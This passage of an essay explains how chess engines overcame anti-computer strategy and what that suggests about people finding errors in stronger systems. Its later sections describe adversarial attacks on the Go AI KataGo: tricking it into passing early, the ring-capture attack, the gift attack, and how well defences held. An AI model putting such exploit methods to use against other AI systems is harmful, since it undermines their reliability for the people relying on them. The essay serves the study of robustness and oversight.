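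On move 39 Fritz, now winning as Black, moved a bishop to c2. It then gave up a rook for a bishop and a knight, which gains a point on Shannon's values but let White's pawns on the a- and b-files advance. Fritz's operator resigned after White's 48th move, the 18th ply counting from the bishop move. Black was still a point ahead in material, so a search would have had to go several plies further to find the loss. Levy thought this was well beyond Fritz's ability.

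### Adams and Kramnik

Michael Adams, then seventh in the world, lost far more heavily to Hydra, a machine that Chrilly Donninger and his team had built with special chess hardware. His match is poor evidence against the strategy because he hardly used it. Chess Scotland (2005) reported that he adopted no anti-computer style. Adams told Arghandewal (2005), in *'Hydra is the Kasparov of computers'*, that he had signed the contract only a month before the match and had no time to change his style. He also had only 20 published Hydra games to study. He guessed that better preparation might have improved his score to 1–5.

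Adams's only draw against Hydra came from an old anti-computer idea. On move 52 of the second game, he gave up a rook for a minor piece and reached a blocked position, or fortress. ChessBase's *Michael Adams mauled by a machine* says that Hydra scored the position as winning for itself, although it could not make progress. So Hydra still misjudged fortresses, but Adams reached only one in six games, and he needed it to save a bad position.

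Kramnik's match against Deep Fritz in Bonn in late 2006 was a much better test. He was world champion, had a copy of the program to practise with, and played for quiet positions in the first five games.

In the first game Kramnik got the ending he wanted, with a good knight against a poor bishop. According to the annotations in Friedel (2022), *Thirty years! Happy Birthday Fritz (6.1)*, he could have won by moving a pawn to e3 on move 30. White's king could then have advanced through e2, d3 and c4 towards Black's weak pawn on b6, much like the king march in Berliner's example. Fritz scored the position at 0.00. Kramnik instead pushed a pawn to a4, and the game ended in a draw. Fritz's team thought it had been equal throughout.

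In the second game, Kramnik played for a win with Black but lost his advantage. He could still have drawn by allowing perpetual check. Instead, with half an hour left on his clock, he moved his queen to e3 to offer an exchange, and Fritz mated him on the next move with 35.Qh7. The Russian editor Alexander Roshal pointed out that the pattern, a queen on h7 protected by a knight on f8, is extremely rare, so a grandmaster would not recognise it automatically. Kramnik had no explanation for the mistake.

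The next three games were drawn. Kramnik, a point behind, gave up quiet play in the sixth and chose the Sicilian Defence. According to ChessBase, Fritz advanced a pawn to e5 on move 25, was a pawn ahead five moves later, and won on move 47. FIDE's *World Chess Champion Vladimir Kramnik vs. Deep Fritz* (2006) confirms the final score of 4–2 to Fritz. Kramnik's quiet approach had given him a chance to win at least one game, but he scored only two points from the five games in which he used it.

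### Faster hardware

The engines' success is hard to explain by faster computers alone, because the number of positions an engine examined each second was a poor guide to how well people did against it.

| Engine and event | Positions a second | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue, 1997 | 200 million | 2½ out of 6 |
| Deep Fritz, 2002 | about 3 million | 4 out of 8 |
| Fritz 9, Bilbao 2005 | 1.6 million | 2 out of 4 |
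| Deep Fritz 10, 2006 | 9.5 million | 2 out of 6 |
| HIARCS 13 on a mobile phone, 2009 | under 20,000 | ½ out of 10 |

The phone achieved a performance rating of 2898 at a tournament in Buenos Aires while examining at most a ten-thousandth as many positions as Deep Blue, though its opponents were much weaker than Kasparov or Kramnik. In Bilbao in 2004, Fritz 8 scored 3½ out of 4 on an ordinary laptop. Nunn, in ChessBase's *Adams vs Hydra* (2005), found this more impressive than Hydra's identical score on special hardware.

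The table omits Hydra because its reported speeds conflict. ChessBase's *Adams vs Hydra the execution continues* gives 200 million positions a second in June 2005, while a report from Bilbao five months later gives 1.5 million for the same number of processors. The lower figure is probably a mistake, since it is slightly below Fritz's speed on a laptop.

Between Kramnik's tie in 2002 and his loss in 2006, Fritz's speed roughly tripled. With alpha-beta search at its best, each extra ply takes about six times as much work on average, so tripling the speed adds less than one ply. That could help Fritz win a few more tactical fights, but it would not let Fritz search far enough ahead to see a ten-move plan through.

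Programs improved a great deal on the same hardware. A rating list based on games between engines put Komodo 8, from 2014, at 3232 and Shredder 9, from about a decade earlier, at 2725, both on a single processor core. Faster computers cannot account for that gap, although Silver (2014), in *Komodo 8*, mentions two strong players who had argued that they were the source of the only real progress in ten years. Part of the gap may not carry over to games against people, as Sonas had warned.

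### Null-move pruning

One of the main improvements in software was to search unpromising moves less deeply. Programmers of Berliner's generation had discarded such moves outright, and often discarded the best move with them. Null-move pruning was safer because it tested a branch with a shallow search before abandoning it.

Suppose the engine is considering a White move that loses the queen for nothing. Black has taken the queen, White has made another move, and it is Black's turn. The engine now lets Black pass, which the rules of chess don't allow, and searches the resulting position to a reduced depth. If Black is still far enough ahead after giving White a free move, a real Black move would almost certainly be at least as good. White would never choose this branch, so the engine drops it without trying Black's real moves.

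The saving depends on how shallow the test is. With ten plies left, a depth reduction of 2 gives a seven-ply test, because the pass itself uses up one ply, and a reduction of 3 gives a six-ply test. In *Verified Null-Move Pruning* (2008, first published in 2002), David-Tabibi and Netanyahu counted the positions their engine examined at several depths. The first two rows below come from their search of 869 middlegame positions, and the last comes from Knuth and Moore's formula.

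| Method | Extra work for going from 9 to 11 plies |
|---|---|
| Null-move pruning, reduction of 3 | 9.9 times |
| Null-move pruning, reduction of 2 | 19.6 times |
| Alpha-beta at its best, 35 legal moves | 35 times |

This also made faster hardware more useful. A machine 35 times faster can search two plies deeper with plain alpha-beta search. With a reduction of 3, it can search about three plies deeper if the work keeps growing at the rate in the table. In a separate set of 138 tactical positions, raising the reduction from 1 to 2 let the engine search to ten plies with 15% more work than it had needed for nine.

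The method has its own horizon effect, because the short test can miss a threat that a full search would find. The engine solved 433 of 434 mate-in-four positions with a reduction of 1, 385 with a reduction of 2, and 379 with a reduction of 3. To catch more of these threats, David-Tabibi and Netanyahu made the engine continue with a slightly shallower normal search instead of dropping the branch at once. This version solved 431 of the positions and beat the ordinary one 68½–31½.

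Null-move pruning also fails in zugzwang, where every legal move leaves a player worse off than passing would. Engines switched it off in endings with only kings and pawns, but zugzwang can occur with other pieces on the board. In the line Kramnik missed in Bonn, Black ends up in zugzwang with a king, bishop and pawns. If Fritz was using null-move pruning there, its search may have treated Black as safe because it let Black pass. That would help explain the score of 0.00, although the position might also have been too deep for an ordinary search to reach.

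Null-move pruning cannot be the main reason for the change after 2003, because it came into use in the early 1990s. According to David-Tabibi and Netanyahu, programs that used it had won every world computer championship since 1992. People were still beating such programs at AEGON years later.

### Late move reductions

Late move reductions spread among engines around the mid-2000s, so their timing fits better. An engine using them sorts the moves with the most promising first, searches the first few to full depth, and searches the rest less deeply. If a later move scores better than the best so far, the engine searches it again to full depth.

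Suppose an engine has to examine all 35 moves in a position. It searches four to full depth and the other 31 two plies less deeply. With plain alpha-beta, each of those 31 takes about 1/35 as much work as before. The total falls from 35 units of work to about five, enough to search slightly more than one ply deeper. The engine can reduce moves in the same way in later positions along each line, so the savings build up, although repeated searches cancel part of them.

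A photograph of Fritz's screen during the second game in Bonn gives an idea of how deep these methods together let it search. ChessBase's *Man vs machine shocker* (2006) reports that Fritz had reached a depth of 18 plies, and 53 in selected lines, after 28 seconds at 9.46 million positions a second. That total of about 265 million positions would let alpha-beta search at its best complete only ten plies if each position had 35 legal moves, or twelve if each had 20.

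Fritz's reported depth was therefore six to eight plies greater. Late move reductions, null-move pruning and the table of repeated positions all contributed to this difference. Fritz did not examine every possible line to 18 plies. *Chess AI* (2021) warns that Stockfish's reported depth of *D* likewise doesn't mean it has considered every variation of that length.

The extra search depth still helped engines against a player attacking behind locked pawns. An engine that searches 18 plies instead of 14 can detect the threat two moves sooner, if it doesn't prune the relevant line, which gives it two more moves to bring its defenders back.

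Rustam Kasimdzhanov, another former FIDE champion, met this kind of defence in Bilbao in 2005. Playing Black against Hydra, he got a King's Indian with a blocked centre and aimed six pieces at White's king. In reports reprinted in ChessBase's *Throwback Thursday* (2024), Levy saw no plan in Hydra's play beyond putting a knight on b5. When Kasimdzhanov moved his last rook into the attack, Hydra took a pawn on a7, then found one defence after another and won. Ten years earlier, HIARCS had taken a pawn in a similar situation against van der Wiel and lost. Hydra was no better at planning, as far as Levy could tell, but it could now defend well enough to take the pawn and still win.

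Locked pawns also gave less protection against sacrifices. Two rounds later, Ponomariov played the French Defence against Hydra and walked his king to b7 behind a blocked centre. Hydra put a knight on e4, where a pawn could take it. Levy (2005), in *Wham! 2½-½ for the machines in Bilbao*, shows that taking it would have let White's d-pawn break through and win at once. Ponomariov declined the knight but still lost on move 29.

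### Did evaluation improve in closed positions?

Engines got better at quiet play. In Bilbao in 2005, Alexander Khalifman lost a long game to Junior, which turned slightly greater mobility into a passed pawn and then into a win. He was amazed that a program could play such a position so well, and compared it to Karpov at his best. A year later, The Washington Times (2006) called Kramnik's opponent, Deep Fritz, "supremely adept" in the quiet manoeuvring positions that Kramnik kept seeking.

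But these positions had open lines somewhere, or could soon open. Engines still had the old fault when the pawns locked completely. In the last round in Bilbao, Junior played a French Defence against Ponomariov, and most of the board was closed by move 18. *8:4 final score for the machines* (Levy, 2005) reports that the engine rated White slightly better, so its operator didn't agree to a draw. Junior moved its pieces back and forth for almost fifty moves, then pushed its f-pawn to f3 and f4. This gave Ponomariov his first chance to play for a win, but the game was drawn. Rybka had the same fault in its loss to Nakamura, but in Junior's game, played at a normal time limit, the human didn't manage to exploit it.

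Programmers worked on the problem with human opponents in mind. Before Fritz's 2006 match against Kramnik, Matthias Wüllenweber of the Fritz team said that programmers feared an opponent who would lock the pawns and leave the engine playing without understanding. Other engines didn't do this, so preparing for them required different work. The team kept Fritz 10 out of that year's computer competitions and spent the time preparing for Kramnik.

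Special code for blocked positions probably wasn't why the strategy stopped working, since it slowed an engine down and programmers such as Hyatt had removed it. General tuning helped more. *The New Chess World Champion* credits Kaufman's method of tuning the evaluation through test games with a large part of Rybka's improvement from version 2.3.1 to version 3. Kaufman also thought that version 3 handled blocked positions much better. But engines had already been winning for four years when it appeared in 2008, so better evaluation of blocked positions helps explain why grandmasters didn't recover, but not why they started losing.

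### Opening books

A team could also keep its engine away from closed positions. In the first game in Bonn, Kramnik chose the Catalan Opening, and Fritz, still following its opening book, took the pawn on c4 on its fourth move. According to the annotations Friedel prints, this was a good choice because the alternatives could have led to a closed game in which Fritz might not have found the pawn break it needed. Against Khalifman in Bilbao, Fritz avoided the Berlin Defence by playing the quiet pawn move d3, as X3D Fritz had against Kasparov.

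Hydra's team chose lines that suited the machine and were unpleasant for people. In its first game against Adams, Hydra played a prepared idea involving a rook move to b1. Its developers claimed that no human could defend the resulting position. Adams told Arghandewal that this was a slight exaggeration, but he agreed that the position was very difficult. He never managed to reach a purely strategic position.

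Even so, opening books didn't reliably prevent a closed centre. Levy describes a blocked or closed centre in four of the twelve games in Bilbao in 2005. The humans scored one point out of four in these games and three out of eight in the rest. They had Black in all four, which may account for the difference. If we include Ponomariov's win over Fritz, in which the pawns on the d- and e-files locked on move 13, the scores become two out of five and two out of seven. Twelve games are too few to show whether closing the centre helped, but the humans no longer gained much by doing so.

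The 2014 match between Stockfish and Nakamura, described below, suggests the same conclusion. Stockfish won even though the organisers didn't let it use an opening book.

### One mistake was enough

Ponomariov forgot that a pawn could capture *en passant*, and Kramnik overlooked a mate in one. In the last round in Bilbao in 2004, Karjakin lost a winning position against Fritz, and Topalov was a pawn up against Junior but drew. Afterwards, Levy (2004) suggested in *Bilbao Man vs Machine* that a grandmaster might play at a 2750 level for 95% of the moves, but would often choose the second- or third-best move in the remaining 5%, when only the best was good enough.

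Levy's percentages were illustrative rather than measured. Taken literally, they give a player a 13% chance of getting through 40 moves without a lapse and a 2% chance of getting through 80. Not every lapse matters, and a closed position reduces the number of moves on which a lapse could lose the game. But anti-computer games tended to be long, which offset part of this benefit.

People made no more mistakes in 2005 than in 1995, but their mistakes mattered more because the engines made fewer in return. Levy noted that two grandmasters can each expect the other to go wrong at some point, and one player's mistake often cancels the other's. After 2003, an engine might still waste twenty moves behind locked pawns, but it seldom made a mistake large enough to lose. In ChessBase's report on the Adams match, Greengard wrote that strong players could now lose consistently without blundering, which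 was relatively new.

Freestyle chess, in which players may consult engines during the game, gives some idea of how much these slips mattered. Greengard mentions that people with laptops had beaten Hydra badly in such a tournament. Their hardware was weaker, but they could use their programs to check for blunders before moving. This suggests that a person protected against tactical mistakes could still exploit Hydra's weaknesses. The evidence is limited because the laptops' engines also contributed good moves.

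### The dates rule out neural networks

Engines closed this gap without neural networks, which later proved very good at long-term play. Every engine in the matches of 2004 to 2006 used alpha-beta search and an evaluation function that people had written. AlphaZero, the neural-network program from Google's DeepMind, appeared in late 2017, twelve years after Ponomariov's win and eleven after Kramnik's defeat, and Stockfish adopted neural evaluation in 2020.

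In August 2014, when Stockfish still had a hand-written evaluation, Nakamura, then ranked fifth in the world, played four games against it in Burlingame, California. In the first two games he could consult an older version of Rybka, which ran on a 2008 laptop and was rated about 200 points below Stockfish. In the other two he had no assistance, but he played White and Stockfish started without a pawn. Stockfish won both pairs of games 1½–½.

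The second game was a fair test of the method that had beaten Rybka in 2008. Nakamura, playing Black, chose the King's Indian and closed all the lines of attack. According to Klein's *Stockfish Outlasts "Rybkamura"*, he may have hoped that Stockfish would weaken its position to avoid the fifty-move rule. But Nakamura opened the game himself by pushing a pawn to f5 on move 115. He followed Rybka's advice because its analysis gave White a dangerous plan and an advantage of almost a pawn. The push left holes around his king. He could not set up a fortress and resigned on move 147.

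Nakamura might have drawn if he had kept the position closed. Klein thought Nakamura could have kept the last game closed too, except that he needed a win to tie the match. So in 2014 a player could apparently still avoid losing to a much stronger engine at a slow time control by locking the pawns, but waiting no longer led the engine to make losing mistakes.

The first half of the match also gives little sign that Nakamura added anything to Rybka. Together they scored ½ out of 2, and the Elo formula predicts about 0.48 for a player rated 200 points below the opponent. The pawn-odds games suggest how much engines had improved since 2008, though two games each is a tiny sample. Milov had scored 1½ out of 2 at pawn odds against Rybka, while Nakamura scored ½ out of 2 against Stockfish.

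### What neural evaluation changed

AlphaZero's network learned to estimate a game's result from the position by training on games the program had played against itself. Kelemen writes that AlphaZero examined only a fraction as many positions as its rivals and exploited the kind of long-term advantages that people had once regarded as their last edge over machines. Stockfish's developers kept its fast alpha-beta search and added a small network to evaluate the positions where the search ended.

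A learned evaluation can deal with two of the faults that closed positions exposed. A network evaluates the pieces and pawns together instead of adding a fixed amount for each legal move, so it can learn that extra rook moves behind a locked pawn chain are worth nothing, provided that its training includes enough such positions.

A neural network should also score positions higher when the pieces have been regrouped for an attack, if such positions usually led to wins in training. The engine can then follow a ten-move plan without searching to the end of it, because the score rises along the way.

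It is harder for an engine to recognise that neither side can win. A position with two extra rooks shut in behind a wall of pawns hardly ever arises in ordinary games, so a network may have few examples to learn from, and neural evaluation has not necessarily removed this fault. To exploit it, a player would first have to survive long enough to reach such a position, as Adams did once in six games.

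### Playing with odds in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, even contests between top grandmasters and engines were no longer interesting. Kelemen writes that the best players can stay even marginally competitive only with material odds, and that free phone software would easily beat any world champion. Levy had foreseen this in 2005, when he proposed that engines give grandmasters a pawn.

Engines have given larger odds since then. In 2020, Komodo, with a neural evaluation, started two pawns down in eight 15-minute games against Nakamura, winning five and drawing three. That same year, it gave the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon a larger head start by playing without a knight, and he won 5–1.

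A version of Leela Chess Zero plays without a knight against anyone on the website Lichess. In *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy*, a player called ArnieChipmunk, who eventually beat it, reports that the engine does well in openings where the position can stay closed. Players in 1995 would have expected the opposite. He found his best chances in sharp lines after 1.e4 e5, where the position opens quickly and Leela follows ordinary opening theory despite the missing knight.

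Playing Black, he chose the Philidor Countergambit, 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 d6 3.d4 f5, which has a terrible reputation when White has all its pieces. Leela took the pawn on e5 and let him play a rook sacrifice that Paul Morphy invented in the 19th century. He needed several attempts to get the position he wanted and failed badly in the first few. Even with three extra passed pawns in a rook ending, he took dozens of moves to win.

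This is one player's experience, and his knowledge of old gambits may partly explain his preference for open games. The missing knight also changes which positions favour each side. Locked pawns can make extra material useless, which is why Nakamura could safely give Rybka two exchanges in 2008. In a knight-odds game the human has the extra material and needs open lines to use it, so a closed position helps the engine. The advice would therefore make sense even if Leela were no better in closed positions than in open ones. But it would have been poor advice against an engine that shuffled its pieces aimlessly once the pawns locked.

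## What does the episode show about finding errors in a stronger system?

Chess players repeatedly exploited systematic errors in programs that calculated far better than they did. It helped that they knew roughly how an engine chose its moves, that most engines worked the same way, that they could try an idea as often as necessary, and that the result of the game showed whether it worked. People who check programs in other fields may have some of these advantages but often lack the last. For example, a foundation that uses a program to decide which research proposals to fund may wait decades to learn whether a grant was worthwhile, and it never learns what the rejected projects would have found.

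### Knowing how the program works

Levy could predict where an engine would go wrong before playing it, because Shannon and Berliner had published the method engines used and its faults. Any strong player who knew that an engine counted legal moves could work out that it would overrate its position behind locked pawns.

A prediction about an engine's weakness still had to fit the particular engine. In 1997 Kasparov expected Deep Blue to play a closed position badly, and it played one very well. General rules could also be wrong, as Sonas found when he looked at which openings had favoured human players.

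This kind of knowledge doesn't depend on having a clear result. If the foundation's staff knew that their program gave credit for citations, they could guess that it would undervalue proposals in new fields, where there are few papers to cite, though the guess would be harder to confirm. They would have less basis for such a guess if the program were a neural network, because nobody writes a network's scoring rules by hand.

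### Faults that many programs share

Levy used the same approach against Chess 4.7 in 1978 and Cray Blitz in 1984. More than twenty years later, engines by other programmers still shuffled their pieces behind locked pawns. A player who understood the fault in one engine could therefore expect to find it in later ones.

However, this also made one engine a poor check on another. In biscuit1953's blocked position, two different engines took the rook and lost, so checking one against the other would not have revealed the mistake. The foundation would have the same problem if it bought a second program that had learned from the same records as the first. Agreement between the two would be reassuring only if they were likely to make different mistakes.

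### Trying again and seeing the result

Nakamura and Rustemov improved their blocking methods by trial and error in games that lasted minutes, and Kramnik practised against his own copy of Fritz. The foundation can experiment in a similar way by submitting the same proposal many times, changing only the name of the applicant's university, and checking whether the recommendation changes. This would expose an inconsistency, but it wouldn't show which recommendation was right.

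In chess, the result of the game usually settled whether the player or the engine had judged the position correctly. Nakamura's checkmate showed that Rybka's extra material was worth little. When nobody played on, the question could stay unresolved, as it did when Mackenzie's assessment of his blocked position differed from Fritz 9's evaluation.

Even a clear result may not show where the mistake was. X3D Fritz lost to Kasparov after an opening that Keres had won with, so the loss alone couldn't show whether the opening or the later play was to blame. Players had to compare games and analyse the moves to find out. In a field without clear results, people would not even know which cases to analyse.

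### Picking the right answer from a team

A chess experiment gives some idea of how much it matters to know the right answer. In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) cite anti-computer tactics, including Nakamura's win over Rybka, as evidence that chess programs have blind spots. They wondered whether a team of AlphaZero players with different styles would have fewer blind spots than a single one.

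They trained a team of ten players within one network, which received a label telling it which player to be. The whole team played as many training games as an ordinary AlphaZero. Player 0 learned only from the results of its games. The other nine also received a bonus for putting their pieces on different squares from those their most similar teammate used. Their reward for each move was

$$r = \lambda\, r_{\text{result}} + (1-\lambda)\left(1 - (d/\ell_0)^3\right)s$$

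Here *λ* sets how much the result counts, *d* is the distance between the player's average piece placement and that of its nearest teammate, and *s* is higher for positions more typical of this player than of that teammate. While *d* is below the target distance *ℓ*₀, the player gains by becoming more distinctive. The bonus is zero at the target and changes sign beyond it, which discourages the player from choosing odd moves just to be different.

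Zahavy and colleagues then gave the players five sets of puzzles. In the Penrose set, which includes fortresses from Guid and Bratko's study, the players only had to judge whether a position was won, drawn or lost. Each player ran 100 million simulations. In each simulation, the program follows a single line to a new position and scores that position with its network. A selection rule then used the players' search statistics, but not the solution, to choose one player's answer.

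| Puzzle set | Puzzles | AlphaZero | Team's chosen answer | At least one player right | Stockfish 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic Test Suite | 1,088 | 97.0% | 97.2% | 99.4% | 99.5% |
| Lichess | 560 | 93.7% | 97.8% | 98.6% | 99.9% |
| Hard Talkchess | 200 | 66.0% | 77.6% | 84.2% | 87.6% |
| Penrose | 53 | 45.3% | 49.7% | 54.7% | 56.6% |
| Challenge | 15 | 30.0% | 42.2% | 53.3% | 51.3% |

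On the Hard Talkchess set, at least one player found the solution to about 168 of the 200 puzzles, but the selection rule chose a correct answer for only about 155. Nobody without the solutions could have known that the team had solved the other 13 or so. Some of this gap is probably luck, especially in the Penrose set, where at least one of ten players guessing among three outcomes will often be right. But a varied team solved more Lichess puzzles than player 0 did in the same number of attempts, so the variety did help.

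The gains were not consistent. In a smaller version with five players and a million simulations, the team's chosen answers solved 17.8% of the Challenge set, while ordinary AlphaZero solved 28.9%. The set has only 15 puzzles, so the difference is fewer than two. Stockfish 15, a single engine searching for 20 minutes a move, did better than the team's chosen answers on every set, although the solutions to the two largest sets had been checked with Stockfish. Stockfish 15 still got more than two-fifths of the Penrose positions wrong, so a top engine could evaluate blocked positions incorrectly well after Stockfish adopted neural evaluation.

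The team also played games against AlphaZero from 74 openings. Player 0 performed 30 Elo points better than AlphaZero, and choosing a suitable player for each opening raised the lead to 50. Zahavy and colleagues made that choice using the results of the players' other games from the same opening. The foundation could also assemble a varied team of programs, but it would have no such results to use in deciding which one to trust.

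### The attack on KataGo

In chess, people understood the fault before they learned to exploit it, but in Go the exploit came first. Go players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid to surround territory, and capture a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, is far stronger than any human. It combines a neural network with the same kind of search as AlphaZero, and its simulations are called "visits".

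*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained solely to beat KataGo. The program started with a random network, played against early versions of KataGo, and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win. During its search, it could query KataGo's network to find out which move KataGo would choose, but it had no access to the network's internal workings.

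The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules in use. Wang and colleagues added a rule against such passes, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 games. They repeated the training against this protected version, and the new attacker found a much more serious weakness.

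The new attacker places a group of stones that KataGo surrounds with a ring of its own. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. A human would see the danger and save the ring, but KataGo usually put its winning chances above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. This resembles the horizon effect. More search helps, but not enough:

| KataGo's visits a move | Attacker's wins | Games |
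|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits per move, and a search of 10 million visits takes more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The attacker loses to human amateurs. Training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

One member of the team, the Go expert Kellin Pelrine, studied the attacker's games and learned to use the method without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically any opponent.

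Other people used the method against several other Go programs, so the fault was widespread. The trained attacker was much less adaptable, winning only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, perhaps because its search modeled its opponent as KataGo. A person who understood the idea could adjust it to a different opponent.

Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before. Their program learned to exploit them from the wins and losses in a great many games, without needing a theory about KataGo's network. The same method would be hard to apply to the foundation's program, because an attacker can't learn to cause bad grants if nobody can tell it which grants were bad.

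### Did the defences hold?

In December 2022, KataGo's developers set 0.08% of its training games to start from positions with such rings. By May 2023, the original attacker had lost most of its effectiveness and won none of its 50 games against a version using 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won again with a slightly different ring.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later KataGo versions and two other defences. One defence trained a program over nine rounds, in each of which an attacker learned to beat the program and the program then learned to resist. The other used a vision transformer instead of KataGo's type of neural network, to see whether the fault came from the network type. The table also includes the May 2023 figures from Wang and colleagues and one result from *Beyond the Board*,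 a summary on the website of the research institute FAR.AI.

| Defended program | Visits a move | New attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

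The attackers had different amounts of training, so the table can't be used to rank the defences. Every attacker in the table won with some version of the ring. Tseng and colleagues also found a new way to beat the December 2023 version, which they called the gift attack. KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones, and a rule against repeating an earlier position then stops KataGo from capturing one in return. This attacker won 91% of its games when KataGo used 512 visits, but did worse when KataGo searched more.

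The defences did make attacks harder. Another new attacker won 81% of its games against the program produced by the nine-round defence when the program used 512 visits, but only 4% when it used 4,096. People also found the improved versions harder to beat. In March 2024 Pelrine beat the December 2023 version, but it was using a single visit per move. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's collection of games, explains that the attack needs more precision as visits increase and is hard for people to learn.

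Training on known examples stopped the known attack, but KataGo didn't learn the general idea that a human learns from a few games. Zahavy and colleagues saw something similar in chess. They let AlphaZero practise from 36 of the 53 Penrose positions, chosen at random, and it then judged 15 of the other 17 correctly. When they instead held back Roger Penrose's original puzzle and all its variations, it judged only 2 of those 17 correctly.

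The May 2024 network is the latest in these tests, so they don't show how well newer versions resist the attacks. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still cites the attacks as ways to exploit KataGo. It also describes how a solver program can settle some disagreements without playing a game to the end. In a life-and-death problem, the solver can prove whether a group of stones can avoid capture by finding a successful reply to every move the opponent could try. The study analyses 83 problems solved this way.

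Such a proof doesn't depend on trusting a strong program's judgement, because anyone can check its lines one by one. But it requires an exact definition of success and a search small enough to finish. The solvers search only the part of the board that matters to the group. The foundation could check parts of a proposal this way, such as a mathematical argument or a budget, but not whether the research would prove valuable.

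### How close in strength did the humans have to be?

The players were experts, and for most of the period the engines were weaker or about as strong. Once the engines became stronger, knowing their faults was rarely enough to win. The chess results therefore provide little evidence about whether people could find and use errors in a system far beyond their own level.

KataGo's losses show that a weaker player can beat a stronger system by exploiting an error in its play. The difference from chess is probably that capturing KataGo's ring of stones wins a large part of the board at once, so the attacker can play badly everywhere else. Most anti-computer positions in chess gave a much smaller advantage. Wang and colleagues warn, however, that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, so other strong systems may not have a fault this large.

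A match in Seoul in July 2026 shows how far ahead of humans KataGo is in ordinary play. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against it, starting each with two extra stones, a lead worth about 18 points. Son reports in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* that Shin chose this handicap because he thought humans could not beat the program on even terms. In the first game, an unexpected early move by KataGo made a month of preparation useless, and he lost.

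Shin won the second game by 4.5 points. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*, he followed a known sequence of more than 50 moves that settled a quarter of the board, which left less room for complications. Levy had also tried to avoid complications in his games. Shin did later start a fight in the centre, which he won. He won the third game by 11.5 points and took the match 2–1.

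The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin had studied KataGo for months. Accounts of the games describe ordinary play for territory rather than an attack with a ring. KataGo recovered part of the 18 points in both of his wins. He said he still couldn't be confident of beating it consistently with two stones.

The conditions also limited KataGo. Yangcheng Evening News' *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026) reports that it ran on four graphics cards, had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during Shin's five hours of thinking time. It reportedly examined about 26,000 variations in 20 seconds. If each variation counts as a visit, KataGo searched less than half as much as the May 2024 version did when it lost 56% of its games to a trained attacker that had no extra stones.
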